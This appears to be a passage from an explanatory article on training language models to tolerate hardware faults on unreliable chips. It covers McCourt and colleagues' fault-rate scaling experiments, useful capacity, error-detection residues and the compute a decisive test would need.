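*Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) added retraining to the bypassing of faulty units. With four permanently faulty units out of about 65,000, a speech recogniser's accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%. Bypassing the faulty units kept accuracy almost unchanged even when a quarter of all units were faulty. When half were faulty, the network also needed retraining to stay close to its original accuracy. AlexNet needed retraining at lower fault rates and still lost 8%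 of its accuracy when half the units were faulty.

These networks were small, and retraining adapted each one to the known faults of a single chip. In a LENNA the faults would keep changing, so a model would have to tolerate losing any of its products.

### Training models at seventeen fault rates

McCourt and colleagues used 40,000 GPU-hours to train thousands of language models on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The models followed the design of Llama 2 and came in 16 sizes, from 7.9 million to 930 million parameters. The researchers trained models of each size at 17 fault rates from 0 to 0.2. The fault rate *p* is the chance that the chip drops a given block of four products.

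The program simulated dropped blocks by setting groups of four numbers to zero in the matrix multiplications of the attention and feed-forward layers. It chose new blocks for each sequence of text but zeroed the same blocks for every token in that sequence. On a real chip, an error would normally affect the calculation for only one token, so the simulated faults lasted longer than real ones would, which may have made them harder to tolerate.

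Training and testing used the same fault rate in the main experiments. Each model's score was its loss on unseen text.

### Useful capacity

To express the cost of faults, McCourt and colleagues ask how large an ordinary model would have to be to do equally well on perfect hardware. For a fault-trained model with *N* parameters, they call that size η and define it by

L(0, η, D) = L(p, N, D)

where L is the loss and *D* the number of training tokens. The useful capacity is η/N. If a fault-trained model with 100 million parameters only matches an ordinary one with 80 million, its useful capacity is 0.8, and tolerating faults takes up the equivalent of the other 20 million.

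Researchers describe low-precision models in a similar way. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) treats using fewer bits as reducing the "effective parameter count". *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) multiplies the parameter count by a factor that depends only on the precision, so a large model loses the same fraction of its capacity as a small one. McCourt and colleagues, however, found that the fraction lost to faults changes with model size.

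### The modified scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. McCourt and colleagues fitted this one separately at each fault rate:

L = E + e^(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²) + e^(β₀ − β₁d)

n = ln(N/N₀) and d = ln(D/D₀)

Here E is the lowest loss that any model size and amount of data could achieve. The next term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the last is the extra loss from limited data. N₀ and D₀ are both fixed at 40 million and only set the scale.

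When the new parameter, α₂, is zero, the size term is the usual power law, in which each doubling of the model removes the same fraction of the extra loss. When α₂ is positive, each doubling removes a larger fraction than the one before.

As the fault rate rose, the size coefficient α₁ fell, so adding parameters helped less at first, while the other size coefficient, α₂, rose, so the benefit grew faster with size. At high fault rates, α₂ levelled off but α₁ kept falling. McCourt and colleagues suggest that the models learn to correct increasingly severe faults until there are too many to correct.

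With unlimited training data and the same E for both models, setting the two losses equal gives

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where c₁ = 1 − α₁(p)/α₁(0) and c₂ = α₂(p)/α₁(0). This curve is a parabola. At first the c₁ term dominates and useful capacity falls with size. In larger models the squared term takes over and capacity recovers. The turning point is at

N* = N₀ × e^(c₁/(2c₂))

For illustration, take c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.02, which are invented values.

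| Parameters | Useful capacity |
|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.90 |
| 490 million (N*) | 0.80 |
| 5.9 billion | 0.90 |
| 119 billion | 1.46 |

The last row shows that the parabola cannot hold indefinitely, because a useful capacity above 1 would mean faults had made a model more capable than an ordinary one of the same size.

### Whether models learn efficient codes

McCourt and colleagues see the recovery as a sign that the models learn what coding theorists call "good" codes. A good code spreads information across many parts, and can make failures very rare while the redundant share stays fixed. The simplest way to protect information is to repeat it, as triple modular redundancy does, but this scales poorly. A larger model performs more calculations, so more of them go wrong, and keeping the total number of failures low takes more and more copies, until almost everything is redundant.

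Such codes are possible in neural networks, at least in theory. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022), co-written by Fiete and Chuang, constructs networks that compute reliably with faulty parts. Their code is modelled on grid cells in the brain, which represent an animal's position much as residues represent a number. Each group of cells repeats its activity at a different spacing, so an error in one group conflicts with the others.

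The new experiments don't show that trained language models contain such codes. The recovery is evidence against simple repetition, but it could have other explanations. For example, larger models have wider layers, in which four missing products may matter less.

The training settings could also have exaggerated the recovery. McCourt and colleagues found that more careful tuning slightly improved large models, but rejected it because the results no longer followed the usual scaling laws. If ordinary large models would have gained more from this tuning than fault-trained ones, the comparison makes fault-trained models look better than they are. The six largest sizes also received no more than 20 training tokens per parameter, while smaller ones received up to 320, so the capacity figures for large models depend on correctly subtracting the loss due to limited data.

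Still, the recovery does not depend on the exact formula. It also appears in the individual results after that subtraction, and the standard scaling law fits the fault-trained models badly.

Larger models also cope better with some other kinds of unreliable hardware. Analog chips calculate with physical quantities such as electric current, which are noisy. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) found that unmodified language models performed close to chance on most of the simulated analog chips it tested. A correction method without retraining raised accuracy by 28.1 percentage points on average. At moderate precision, it brought models with 8 and 14 billion parameters within 4 points of their normal accuracy, while models with 1 to 2 billion stayed further behind. So size can help even when a model has never trained with faults, which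 makes it harder to credit the recovery to codes learned in training. Earlier work on noise-trained language models, such as the versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B in *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), offers little evidence on this point because, as McCourt and colleagues note, it did not follow one design across many sizes.

### The extra training data

Useful capacity assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves out another cost. The coefficient β₁ measures how quickly the loss falls as data increases, and it was smaller at higher fault rates. If an ordinary model trained on δ tokens has the same data-related loss as a fault-trained model trained on *D* tokens, then

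ln(D/δ) = (β₀(p) − β₀(0))/β₁(0) + (1 − β₁(p)/β₁(0)) × d

The last term grows with *d*, so the extra data needed increases faster than the training set. If faults leave β₀ unchanged and reduce β₁ by 5%, a model trained with faults on 40 billion tokens would need about 1.4 times as much data as an ordinary model, and one trained with faults on 40 trillion would need twice as much. The largest training set in the experiments had 35 billion tokens, so the estimate for commercial scale is an extrapolation.

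The extra data is a one-time expense, but the reduced capacity matters every time someone uses the model. A model with a useful capacity of 0.5 needs twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, so the chip must use less than half the energy per operation to save energy overall. Lowering the voltage by 30% would roughly halve the energy per operation, before counting the residue circuits.

### Fault rates above the training rate

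McCourt and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model at six fault rates, with eight amounts of data and eight random starting points. They then varied the fault rate in testing to see what happens when a chip produces more or fewer faults than expected.

Models trained without faults deteriorated as soon as faults appeared, and those trained on more data deteriorated faster. At high enough fault rates, models trained on more data performed worse than those trained on less. *Scaling Laws for Precision* reports a similar effect in models whose weights were rounded after normal training. McCourt and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on a few extremely large weights and activations, which become more numerous during training. A single fault in one of them can ruin the output.

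Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training, regardless of the amount of training data.

The measurement separates two kinds of damage. Faults can spread a model's probabilities more evenly across possible next tokens, which engineers could reverse by rescaling the scores. They can also change the scores relative to each other, which rescaling cannot repair. The capacity figures include only the second kind, but fault-trained models also kept the spread of their probabilities constant up to the fault rate used in training.

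The "almost no capacity" result compares a fault-trained model with the same model running without faults, so it leaves out any capacity the model lost in becoming robust. The researchers also averaged each prediction over 1,000 random sets of faults. The average shows how often the model would choose each token over many runs, but not how far a single prediction might be from that average.

Results for image classifiers are mostly similar. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained their RandBET classifier at a 1% bit error rate with a weight limit of 0.1, then tested it at other rates. At a 0.5% bit error rate, its classification error was 6.36%, compared with 6.95% for weight clipping alone. At 1.5%, it was 8.65%, compared with 12.22%. Training with bit errors therefore helped at both rates, but more at the higher one.

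Too few faults can occasionally reduce accuracy as well. Hirtzlin, Bocquet and colleagues (2019), in *Outstanding Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, trained networks with one-bit weights and found that, on handwritten digits, accuracy was highest when the error rate in testing matched the one in training. In a network trained with 30% of its weights wrong, 48% of the first layer's neurons gave the same output for every image when tested without errors, compared with 13% when tested at the training rate. Removing the errors had shifted these neurons' sums to one side of the threshold that decides their output. The effect did not occur on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

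The safest choice is usually to train for the highest fault rate the chip might reach. But the model then needs more capacity and training data, even if the chip seldom reaches that rate.

### What the experiments leave out

McCourt and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations needed to show how error detection and training work together.

| | Ordinary training | Fault-aware training |
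|---|---|---|
| Raw errors reach the model | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chip detects and drops errors | Deteriorates as soon as faults appear | Loses almost nothing up to the training rate |

The results show that training helps a model run on a chip that drops errors, but not how much dropping errors helps a trained model, because the study includes no model trained on raw, undetected errors. The reason to expect a benefit is that a raw error can be of any size, while dropping a block always causes a limited loss. The 2018 experiments support this for small networks without fault-aware training. Vinck and colleagues also found that very large faults made training unstable, which suggests that a model would struggle to learn from raw errors. However, neither result measures the benefit of detection in a trained language model. Clipping would also limit the size of errors, and McCourt and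 colleagues do not compare it with dropping blocks.

Soft errors are rare on a chip at normal voltage, so fault-aware training is seldom worthwhile and detecting the errors is probably more useful. Dropping a faulty block would still prevent an enormous error, but it could spoil an answer if the block contained one of the few weights an ordinary model depends on.

The simulation assumes that the chip detects every error. A residue based on 7 catches any single flipped bit in the running total, because the flip changes the total by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7. Two flips can go undetected if their combined change is a multiple of 7. For example, if one adds 2²⁰ and another subtracts 2¹⁷, the total rises by 917,504, which is 7 × 131,072, so the remainder stays the same. An error of random size would go undetected about one time in seven.

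The missed errors could matter at the fault rates in the study. If 1% of blocks had an error of random size and the check missed a seventh of them, about 4.5% of sums of 128 products would contain an undetected error. In Demirkiran and colleagues' simulations, BERT-Large, an early transformer trained without faults, began to lose accuracy when about 0.04% of such sums were wrong. Checking several residues would catch more errors but make the circuits larger. Fault-aware training might also raise the tolerable rate, but no model in the study was exposed to undetected errors.

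### The conjecture and the cost of testing it

McCourt and colleagues conjecture that fault-trained models are formally fault-tolerant. This would mean that, below some threshold fault rate, useful capacity stays above a fixed positive fraction however large the model becomes:

lim η/N ≥ c for every p below the threshold, as N and D grow without limit

The measurements cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether faults raise E, the lowest achievable loss. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.55 without faults and 1.60 with them. An ordinary model of some finite size can reach 1.60, so η can never exceed that size. Useful capacity would then shrink towards zero as *N* grows, even if it had been recovering across all the sizes tested. If faults do not raise E, or raise it very little compared with the remaining loss due to limited size, useful capacity could level off near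 1.

Even the largest models in the study were too far from the lowest achievable loss, E, for the results to distinguish between these outcomes. Their limited size still added at least about half of E to the loss. The researchers could not estimate E separately at each fault rate, so they fixed it at 1.55 for all of them.

They estimate that a decisive experiment would need models with about 100 billion parameters and around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or about 100 million GPU-hours. That is 2,500 times as many GPU-hours as they used, and they compare it to the total training budget of Llama 3 405B. They consider such an experiment out of reach for university researchers.

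Smaller experiments could show whether the large one is worthwhile. McCourt and colleagues propose training on simple or artificial data, where even small models can approach the lowest achievable loss. They have also released their trained models so that others can look for error-correcting codes in the weights and activations. Measuring the benefit of error detection should take much less compute, since training one of the 50-million-parameter models on raw errors would be enough for a first comparison.
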